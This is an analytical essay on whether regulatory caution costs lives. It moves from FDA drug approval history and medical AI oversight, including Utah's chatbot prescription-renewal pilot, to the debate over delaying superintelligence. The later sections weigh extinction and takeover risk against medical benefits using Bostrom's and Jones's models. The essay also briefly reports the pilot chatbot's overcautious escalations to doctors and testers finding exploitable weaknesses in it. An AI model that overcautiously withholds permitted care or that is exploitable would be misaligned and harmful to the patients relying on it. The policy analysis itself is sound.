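A drug regulator can expect hearings and headlines after approving a harmful drug but hears from almost nobody after holding back a good one, because the patients it would have saved never find out. The economist Milton Friedman, quoted on the economics website Econlib, thought this made the FDA far too cautious. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* quotes Alexander Schmidt, who ran the agency in the 1970s, as saying that the FDA could not find one congressional hearing about a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count.

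The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution* asks how many people died waiting for a life-saving drug to be approved. The question is fair, but it covers only drugs that turned out well. A regulator who approved everything two years earlier would also have approved drugs that were about to fail in trials.

Officials are blamed more for approving a harmful drug than for refusing a good one. This gives them a motive to refuse good drugs, but doesn't prove that they refuse too many. Drug companies press hard for approval, and patients' groups have made delays much more visible since AIDS activists protested outside the FDA in 1988.

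### Peltzman's study and the drug lag

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure what the 1962 law had cost. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many there would have been without the law, Peltzman used the model

n = a + bX + cP − kN,

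where n is the number of new drugs in a year, X and P reflect recent sales of prescriptions and doctors' services, and N is the number of drugs already introduced. He fitted the constants a, b, c and k to data for 1948–1962. The idea is that companies keep adding drugs until they have as many as the market will support. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole shortfall of 25 to the law.

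Fifteen years of data is weak support for that estimate, because the figure of 25 would also include the effects of anything else that changed after 1962. A comparison with Britain is more persuasive. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

Peltzman estimated that the law caused a net loss equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases, even though some of the drugs it kept off the market seem to have been ineffective. Using the American Medical Association's evaluations, he classed 8 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 as ineffective or unproven, compared with 2 of 94 from 1964–70. But he calculated that patients had never wasted much on such drugs compared with what they gained from good ones.

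This figure measures money, not deaths, and the paper does not consider safety. Peltzman did consider it in a longer study. According to Seidman, he thought the safest conclusion was that the law had neither made drugs much safer nor blocked any extraordinary advance, though he suspected that society would gain by accepting more risk in return for speed. His work therefore only weakly supports the claim that the FDA's caution has killed many people.

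Defenders of the 1962 law usually cite thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. An FDA reviewer had kept it off the American market under the old rules, but Seidman records that American doctors received over 2.5 million "experimental" tablets and gave the drug to about 20,000 patients, and that ten deformed babies were born as a result. Charles Hooper and David Henderson, in an article excerpted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, argue that the 1962 law would have done "little or nothing" to prevent the tragedy, since the old rules had already kept the drug off the market, and that it has caused deaths for six decades. But the law did bring experimental use of drugs under FDA control, so it addressed the American part of the disaster.

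The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the drugs available in Britain and the United States and concluded that Americans had lost more than they gained by waiting. The FDA answered that Americans lacked no important drug "known to be safe and effective". Seidman points out that this answer is nearly circular, because the FDA decides what counts as known. The agency approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, and FDA staff blamed one official who distrusted anything the companies told him.

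One of the missing heart drugs was practolol, a beta-blocker that Peltzman mentioned when senators challenged him to name an example. It later turned out to damage some patients' eyes and scar the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s. Trials showed that other beta-blockers reduce deaths after a heart attack. Regulators' caution about practolol spared Americans some serious injuries, but their slowness to approve beta-blockers in general probably led to deaths that the drugs could have prevented.

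### What later research found

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for faster reviews. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that the extra speed saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. Its "extreme upper bound" for the harm was about 56,000 life-years lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons.

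The result favours faster review, but the life-years saved are converted from money. The researchers estimated a gain of $18–31 billion, which matches their life-years at $100,000 each. Drug companies received $11–13 billion of this. Consumers gained $5–19 billion, or 50,000 to 190,000 life-years at the same rate, and the low end of that range is slightly below the upper bound for harm. A later summary by Philipson and Sun valued the harm to safety at up to $16.6 billion, so faster review probably did more good than harm, but with a smaller net benefit than the headline numbers.

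Harm can also take years to appear. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Nicholas Downing and colleagues reported in JAMA in 2017 that 71 of 222 new drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 (32%) later had a significant safety problem, which usually led to a new warning rather than a withdrawal. The drug lag had also largely reversed by that decade, when the FDA approved most new drugs before its European counterpart did, according to an earlier study by Downing's team.

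The right amount of caution seems to depend on the disease. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated how much risk of a false approval would minimise total harm to patients. Drug trials usually limit this risk to 2.5%. They found that roughly 25% would be better for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, but that 2.5% was too lenient for some less deadly conditions.

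Regulators can sometimes save time without accepting weaker evidence. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, found "unprecedented net benefits" from the accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. The first two American vaccines had each been tested in a randomised trial with at least 30,000 people. Manufacturing doses before the results were in saved much of the time, and it risked money more than patients.

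### Early access, later proof

In 1992, the FDA introduced accelerated approval, which accepts less certainty about a drug's benefit so that patients can get it sooner. A company can sell a drug for a serious illness once the drug improves a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must then run another trial to confirm that patients benefit.

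Companies have often been slow to finish the confirmatory trials required after accelerated approval. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals had unfinished confirmatory trials, and that 35 of those 104 had missed a planned completion date. Ian Liu and colleagues reported in JAMA in 2024 on 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs with more than five years of follow-up. Only 20 had been shown to help patients live longer or better, yet the FDA had given 29 regular approval, so at least nine received it without that evidence. Companies had withdrawn ten, and the other seven were still waiting for a decision.

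A drug can remain on sale for years after a failed trial. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

Once a drug is on sale, its maker has less reason to finish the confirmatory trial quickly, and patients have less reason to join it and risk getting a placebo. Congress responded in 2022 by letting the FDA require that the trial be under way before approval. Medical software has the same problem, because a hospital that already believes an alert saves lives will be reluctant to turn it off for half its patients.

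### How medical AI reaches patients

Most medical AI in the United States faces far less demanding rules than drugs do. The FDA treats software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device, and it clears most such devices on the grounds that they are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The maker usually shows that its software reads a set of scans about as accurately as the older product, and seldom has to show that patients do better. Small losses in accuracy could also add up over successive comparisons. If each of ten successive products were 2% less accurate than the one before, the tenth would be about 18% less accurate than the original.

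By mid-2025 the FDA had listed more than 1,200 AI devices. John Lin and colleagues examined the public summaries for 691 of them in a JAMA Health Forum paper that year. Six summaries reported a randomised trial and three reported patients' health outcomes, though the summaries may omit some studies. The FDA had received 489 reports of problems involving 36 of the devices, including 30 injuries and one death. Those counts are reassuring only if hospitals notice and report such failures, and a missed diagnosis is easy to blame on the doctor instead of the device.

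Other software isn't reviewed at all. Under a 2016 law, a program that advises doctors isn't a device if, among other conditions, it doesn't analyse medical images and the doctor can check the basis for its advice. On January 6, 2026, the FDA loosened its interpretation of the law. It no longer intends to enforce device rules on otherwise exempt software just because the software gives a single recommendation, provided only one is clinically appropriate. Separate guidance issued the same day let more wearable devices that estimate measurements such as blood pressure count as wellness products, if their makers don't claim the devices detect disease. Martin Makary, who led the FDA at the time, co-wrote the estimate that medical errors kill 250,000 Americans a year.

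The exemption for software that advises doctors is based on the assumption that they will catch bad recommendations. That is plausible when a doctor has time to consider one patient, but less so on a busy ward. Epic's first sepsis model, which missed two-thirds of cases, reached hundreds of American hospitals without FDA clearance.

The European Union requires outside review of more software. Under its device regulation, most programs that inform diagnosis or treatment need a certificate from an independent "notified body". This body examines the clinical evidence, which need not include a randomised trial. The EU's AI Act adds requirements for these products on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, but it does not require proof that patients live longer. The added requirements were due to apply from August 2027, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying and simplifying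 them.

In Britain, makers can still certify much low-risk software themselves. The medicines regulator has planned stricter categories. Since 2024 it has also tested a few products with their makers, in a programme called AI Airlock, to work out what evidence to require. Since June 2025, device makers have had stronger duties to monitor products on sale. The body that assesses treatments for the National Health Service can recommend a promising tool for a limited period while hospitals collect evidence. This resembles accelerated approval, but the health service can stop paying more easily.

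### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah became the first state to let an AI system renew prescriptions. The company Doctronic runs a chatbot that checks a patient's prescription, asks about side effects and other medicines, then renews the drug or passes the case to a doctor. It covers about 190 drugs for long-term conditions and can't start a patient on a new drug or prescribe controlled substances.

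Making the case for Doctronic's chatbot, which renews prescriptions in Utah, co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare (*Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*) that 125,000 Americans die preventably each year because they don't take their medication, and that about 30% of the problem comes from "friction" in getting it. Multiplying the two gives 37,500 deaths a year, or about 375 in Utah, which has roughly 1% of the US population. But Pavelle counts being unable to afford the medicine as friction, which the chatbot can't fix, and many patients who run out do get a renewal from their doctor. The pilot could therefore prevent far fewer deaths than that, and nobody has estimated how many.

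Utah's pilot program for AI prescription renewals launched with little evidence. Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) reports that the system's treatment plans matched doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions* (2026) gives a figure of 80% for diagnoses, from a paper by the company's own scientists. Neither figure concerns renewals, and Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Inquirer that Utah should have demanded renewal data first.

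Utah required safeguards in its AI prescription renewal pilot. In the first phase, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, a clinician reviews prescriptions soon after the system issues them, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), though Fierce Healthcare describes this as a check on 10% of cases. The third phase relies on reviews of random samples. Healthesystems' *Utah Launches AI Prescription Renewal Pilot Program for Chronic Conditions* (2026) lists 250 patients for the first phase and 1,000 for the second.

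Those numbers are enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, the chance of seeing no dangerous renewals would be 78% among 250 patients with one renewal each, and 29% among all 1,250. At that rate, a million renewals would include about 1,000 dangerous ones.

Over the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. Doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. The state also reports that 97% of the recommendations were appropriate, counting any that either the first doctor or a second one approved. Only cases that the first doctor questioned went to a second, so the second opinion could only raise the figure. Of the system's decisions to pass a case to a doctor, 31% seemed overcautious. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal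 recommendations* quotes the state as calling this caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

The reviewing doctors work for Doctronic, and agreement with a doctor doesn't guarantee a good outcome for the patient. About three months into the pilot, a status report in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* mentioned no serious safety incidents, but outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit. The report also acknowledged that the state had no robust evidence of benefit yet. Checking safety before benefit makes sense for protecting patients, but it means Utah waived its rules for a benefit it had not yet begun to measure.

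The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it was live. On April 20, it called for the pilot's immediate suspension, arguing that each renewal is a chance to adjust doses and catch new side effects. Its chairman, Alan Smith, gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient has developed a stomach ulcer. Public Citizen (2026) backed the board. The state refused the next day because doctors were still checking every renewal. That was a good reason in the first phase, but it won't apply in the third, when doctors will no longer check every renewal.

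In response to some of the criticism, the state has removed several drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats, and started an independent review. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides also list better use of patients' health records and clearer terms on liability. Clearer terms matter because, as *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes, Doctronic's terms of service had disclaimed liability. The state had also agreed not to enforce its professional-conduct laws if the company kept to the contract.

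Utah expanded its AI experiment before the results were in. It approved a second company, Legion Health, to renew some psychiatric drugs, citing up to 500,000 residents without adequate access to mental health care. Legion's monthly reports must include complaints and adverse outcomes, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that four companies had pilots by October, and *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) lists acne care and physical therapy after childbirth among the new uses. These uses are unlikely to save many lives or cause many deaths. Convenience and access are good reasons to try them, but they don't justify much risk.

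### Chatbots that give medical advice

General chatbots reach far more people than Utah's pilot and have much less oversight. The FDA told the Philadelphia Inquirer in July 2026 that it had not authorised any AI chatbot. Companies can still offer health information if they say it doesn't replace a doctor's diagnosis or treatment, so OpenAI needed no clinical trial to launch ChatGPT Health.

Nobody has a reliable count of the harm. Device makers must report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, but a company whose chatbot isn't a device has no such duty. Most of the evidence comes from individual cases. In 2025, doctors in Seattle described a man who developed bromide poisoning after replacing table salt with sodium bromide. He said he had made the switch after consulting ChatGPT, but the doctors couldn't see his conversation, so they couldn't tell exactly what ChatGPT had advised.

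Strict rules could backfire if they applied only to specialised medical products. Mulligan argues that any assessment of drug regulation should count the unapproved and possibly unsafe treatments that people use while they wait. Similarly, a patient who can't get a tested medical chatbot may ask an untested general one. This is a good reason to make approval of the tested product quick and to collect reports of harm from the general one.

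### Would drug-style trials suit software that changes monthly?

A drug's formula stays the same after its trial, but an AI company may replace its model several times before a trial ends. At the pace of the CONCERN trial, recruiting the 22,000 patients needed to detect a 20% fall in hospital deaths would take a little over four months. Software that changed monthly would be on its fifth version by then. Detecting a smaller effect, or an effect on rarer deaths, would take far longer. Requiring a new trial for every update would also discourage companies from fixing faults.

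But frequent updates don't justify skipping trials. Researchers can test a service as it is updated and measure the average effect of the versions patients received. Regulators similarly allow flu vaccine strains to change from year to year without a new trial of whether each version prevents illness. They can do this because long experience has linked the antibodies a vaccine produces to protection. Medical AI needs an equivalent link between accuracy on test cases and patients' survival. The ECG software that failed to change doctors' decisions shows that this link can't be assumed.

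The FDA lets a company submit a plan describing future updates to an AI product and how it will test them, and then make those updates without a new application. This controls accuracy well if the test cases resemble current patients, but it can't establish a benefit that nobody measured.

A trial also delays any benefit for the comparison group. If an alert cut ward deaths from 3.1% by a fifth, about 68 of the 11,000 patients without it would die who would have lived with it. If it instead raised deaths by a fifth, releasing it to a million patients without a trial would cause about 6,200 extra deaths. A company that expects to save thousands of lives should find the 68 deaths hard to accept, but the trial is still worth running because it could prevent the much larger harm.

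Such trials are most worthwhile for software that acts without a doctor's approval in dangerous conditions, or that companies promote as preventing deaths. A program that drafts a doctor's notes needs accuracy checks and a way to report errors. Utah's renewals fall in between, and the state could run a trial cheaply by randomly offering some eligible patients the chatbot and others the usual route. If 10% of patients were normally hospitalized each year, a trial would need about 27,000 people to detect a fall to 9%. The pilot's first two phases would include far fewer, but a service that removed a major obstacle to treatment would soon have that many patients.

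## Does the argument extend to advanced AI as a whole?

The broadest version of the argument from lives saved is that advanced AI would cure diseases, so anyone who slows it down lets patients die. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) wrote that AI could fix "scores of common causes of death", from car crashes to pandemics, and called preventing such AI "a form of murder". The manifesto doesn't estimate how many lives AI would save or when. Fortune asked at the time about the lives AI might end.

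Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, described the medical promise in far more detail in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagined AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies. He predicted that it would compress the next 50–100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5–10 years. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* quotes this prediction. Amodei also wrote that life expectancy might double to 150.

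Amodei calls his predictions guesses, and he thinks most people underestimate both the benefits and the risks of AI. He does not conclude that slowing AI is murder. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that it is "deeply unclear" whether society is mature enough to handle the power AI will bring.

The broad version matters most for proposals to stop the most capable AI altogether. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI because they think superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would almost certainly kill everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was one of the first to warn of that danger, but in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) he replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since everyone alive today would then die of other causes.

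### How much risk would longer lives justify?

Suppose that people have L0 years left on average without the AI and L1 years with it, and that the AI has a probability p of killing everyone as soon as it arrives. With the AI, the average person can expect (1 − p) × L1 years. Someone who cares only about expected years would therefore accept the AI if

(1 − p) × L1 > L0, which gives p < 1 − L0/L1.

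If the AI would raise the average from 40 years to 80, any risk below one half is acceptable. A 49% chance of killing about eight billion people amounts to four billion deaths on average, and this rule would still favour going ahead. The limit rises with the promised benefit:

| Average years left with the AI (40 without it) | Highest acceptable risk of killing everyone |
|---|---|
| 42 | 5% |
| 60 | 33% |
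| 80 | 50% |
| 1,400 | 97% |

Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years is how long people would live on average if medicine gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year.

Driverless cars can't save more people than die on the roads, which limits the risk their benefits could justify. L1 has no such limit. Someone who wants to release a dangerous AI can make almost any risk look acceptable by predicting that it will lengthen people's lives, and nobody can check the prediction beforehand.

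Few people choose this way. Bostrom notes that most would refuse a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them, and might still refuse if winning gave them one more year on top, although under the rule they should then accept. One way to allow for this is to count each extra year for somewhat less than the one before. With a value typical in health economics for this decrease, the highest acceptable risk of death for going from 40 remaining years to 80 falls from 50% to about 40%, so someone who values years this way would refuse both coin flips.

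Under the rule, the acceptable risk also depends on how long a person has left to live. If the AI left everyone with 80 years to live, someone who now has 10 years left should accept a risk of up to 87.5%, but a child who has 70 years left should accept only up to 12.5%. Bostrom agrees that people who are old or ill have more reason to want superintelligence soon. But a single launch would expose everyone to the same risk, including those who had refused it.

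### Economic growth and the risk of extinction

Advanced AI might also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculates how much extinction risk that would justify. The answer depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer, which economists measure with γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. When γ is 2 or more, getting richer can improve life only up to a limit.

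In Jones's first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% risk of extinction. He values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, or six times average consumption. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as this multiple is below 10, the ratio of growth to risk. The multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose.

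If γ is 1, consumption has to rise 55-fold before the multiple reaches 10, so the best choice is to use the AI for 40 years and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio of growth to risk is only 5, and it is best not to use the AI at all. Jones says the annual risks of 1% and 2% are "completely made up".

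His second model has a single risk of extinction at launch, and the AI may also halve the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The highest acceptable risks are:

| γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1%. Halving the death rate with no extra growth would justify about 26%. This is lower than the 50% that the simple rule gives for a doubling of life expectancy, because Jones gives less weight to years in the distant future. If γ is above 1, as much of the economics literature assumes, the case for taking a large risk depends almost entirely on the promised medical benefits, which Andreessen and Amodei stress.

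The same figures suggest spending a great deal on making AI safer. Jones values a statistical life at about $10 million, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth about $100,000 to each American, more than two years of average consumption. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025) lists a follow-up paper on how much society should spend to reduce this risk.

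### Deaths during a delay

Jones compares using AI with not using it, but a regulator might also delay it until it is safer. Bostrom puts the world's deaths at 170,000 a day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of everyone alive. If superintelligence prevented all these deaths from the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would lead to 62 million deaths. The delay would still save lives on balance if the year of safety work cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

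Bostrom's model makes a similar comparison over many years. In a basic version, 2.5% of people die each year until launch, and the survivors of a successful launch live another 1,400 years on average. Suppose that launching today would carry a 50% risk of killing everyone, and that safety work reduces this risk by a tenth each year:

| Years of delay | Risk at launch | People who die before launch | Expected years per person |
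|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 700 |
| 9.4 | 19% | 21% | 910 |
| 30 | 2% | 53% | 670 |

In the first year, waiting cuts the risk by five percentage points while 2.5% of people die. After 9.4 years, waiting another year would cut the risk by only about two points, which no longer makes up for the deaths. The best delay is therefore 9.4 years. It would be eight months if the initial risk were 20%.

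These delays are probably too short, because the model's death rate is more than three times the real one. Bostrom chose 2.5% because it gives people an average of 40 years left if the rate never changes. But most people die in old age, so a population with 40 years left on average loses far fewer people each year. A rate of 1% is more realistic, even allowing for today's population getting older. Using that rate lengthens the best delay from 9.4 years to about 17 if the initial risk is 50%, and from eight months to more than eight years if it is 20%.

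Other assumptions matter just as much. If safety work cuts a 50% risk by only 1% a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch immediately, because waiting barely reduces the risk. But if people also value each future year 3% less than the year before, the best choice is to wait 29 years. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended Jones's model to include safety progress during a pause. After correcting a coding error in August 2025, Houlden found that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

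Bostrom suggests developing superintelligence quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished system to study, and this is a good reason to save some of the delay for the end. But the pause requires companies to stop just when the system is most valuable, and Bostrom himself notes that the leading developers are only a few months apart.

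He also lists ways a pause could do harm. Development might move to less careful countries or to secret military projects. Hardware would keep improving, so AI might advance more suddenly when the pause ended. A temporary ban could become permanent. These are some of the strongest arguments for speed, because they would matter even to someone who cared only about avoiding extinction. But they are objections to badly designed pauses, and don't show that launching early is safe.

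Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any policy, but Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, gave the paper the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it" in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, reads both Bostrom and Amodei as arguing for faster AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. In Bostrom's model, older people should be less willing to wait, but their willingness may depend far more on how dangerous they think AI is than on their age.

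### Risks that no trial can measure

Nobody can measure the risk of extinction by running a trial, as a hospital can when it tests an alert on 22,000 patients, or by expanding in stages, as a regulator can require of a robotaxi company. There is only one human population, and no one would survive to record a failure. Years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence about a new system that is much more capable than earlier ones. Waymo's past safety record is similarly limited as evidence about updated software, although a faulty update could not cause extinction.

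Researchers can still test a system before releasing it. In the version of Bostrom's model that includes testing, a system's chance of failing each test equals its risk of killing everyone. If the risk stayed the same between tests, a system with a 10% risk would pass five in a row 59% of the time, and one with a 20% risk would do so 33% of the time. Even a 10% risk of extinction is enormous, and five passes would do little to distinguish it from a 20% risk, though they would be good evidence that the risk was not 95%.

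L1 is just as uncertain. No medicine has ever given an old person the death rate of a 20-year-old, and the arrhythmia drugs did what their makers intended and still killed patients. Amodei expects experiments on animals and people to limit how fast even a very intelligent AI could make progress. If cures arrived gradually, the deaths from a one-year delay would build up over many years, as they do for a fleet of cars, instead of starting at 62 million.

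Bostrom thinks superintelligence is more like risky heart surgery than Russian roulette, because people will die without it. He is right that doing nothing isn't safe. But surgeons know how many earlier patients died, and no such record exists for superintelligence. Each patient can also refuse surgery, whereas nobody else can refuse superintelligence if one company or government goes ahead.

### Irreversible loss and future generations

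NHTSA could make airbags gentler after they had killed children, and California could bar Waymo from its freeways. But if a government wrongly judged superintelligence safe, there might be nobody left to correct the mistake. Wrongly refusing to allow it would be easier to reverse, since a later government could change the decision. Bostrom could fairly reply that a later reversal wouldn't help the people who die in the meantime. Their deaths are also irreversible, but humanity would still have the chance to correct the mistake.

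Bostrom's analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* covers only the interests of people alive today. Commenters on the online version objected that most people also care about their children and about whether humanity survives. One added that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality. If five generations in a row had each accepted a 50% risk of extinction, humanity would have had about a 3% chance of surviving them all. Bostrom replied that he doesn't consider counting only existing people's interests the correct moral view overall, only one part of a more complicated one, and that working out its implications is useful.

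Jones found that counting future generations lowers the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving much more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk above 90%, even with γ at 3, because all later generations would live longer too. His model holds the birth rate constant, so the population would also grow faster. In his simpler example without that growth, doubling life expectancy would justify a risk of up to 50%.

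These results assume that the choice is between AI now and never. Future generations would lose very little if a safer AI arrived somewhat later. Suppose humanity would last another 10,000 years if it avoids extinction, with about as many people alive at any time as now. A ten-year delay would deprive people of AI's benefits for a thousandth of that period, so it would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.1 percentage points. On this view, the value of the future is a reason to develop advanced AI eventually and a strong reason to wait until it is safer.

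Jones also notes that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is much worse, since nobody would be left to recover. If they are right, all his limits are too high.

### Medicine without the most dangerous systems

The choice between superintelligence and today's medicine also leaves out medical AI that is much less dangerous. Fortune asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine. Hospital alerts and programs that predict protein shapes don't need the capabilities that would let an AI take over the world. A government could speed up trials of such tools while delaying more general systems, but the phrase "any deceleration of AI" covers slowing down either kind.

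Better medicine from other sources would also reduce the risk worth taking for superintelligence. If people would live 80 more years with superintelligence and 40 without it, the simple rule permits a risk of up to 50%. If safer tools raised the 40 to 60, the limit would fall to 25%. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments could justify waiting much longer, perhaps 50 years, though he doesn't estimate how likely they are without superintelligence.

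Those who favour speed can reply that specialised tools won't be enough. Amodei expects the large gains to come from AI that does nearly everything a biologist does, including designing experiments and inventing new methods, and not from a tool for analysing data. Jones thinks the AI most likely to transform living standards is also the most likely to be dangerous. A ban as broad as the one Yudkowsky and Soares propose, which covers research into better AI algorithms, could also hold back medical tools.

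The number of lives lost to a slowdown would therefore depend on how much of this medical work needs the most dangerous systems. Alerts for deteriorating patients clearly don't need them. Inventing treatments for ageing might, but a company that makes this argument should have to explain which treatments need the more dangerous system and why a safer one could not find them.
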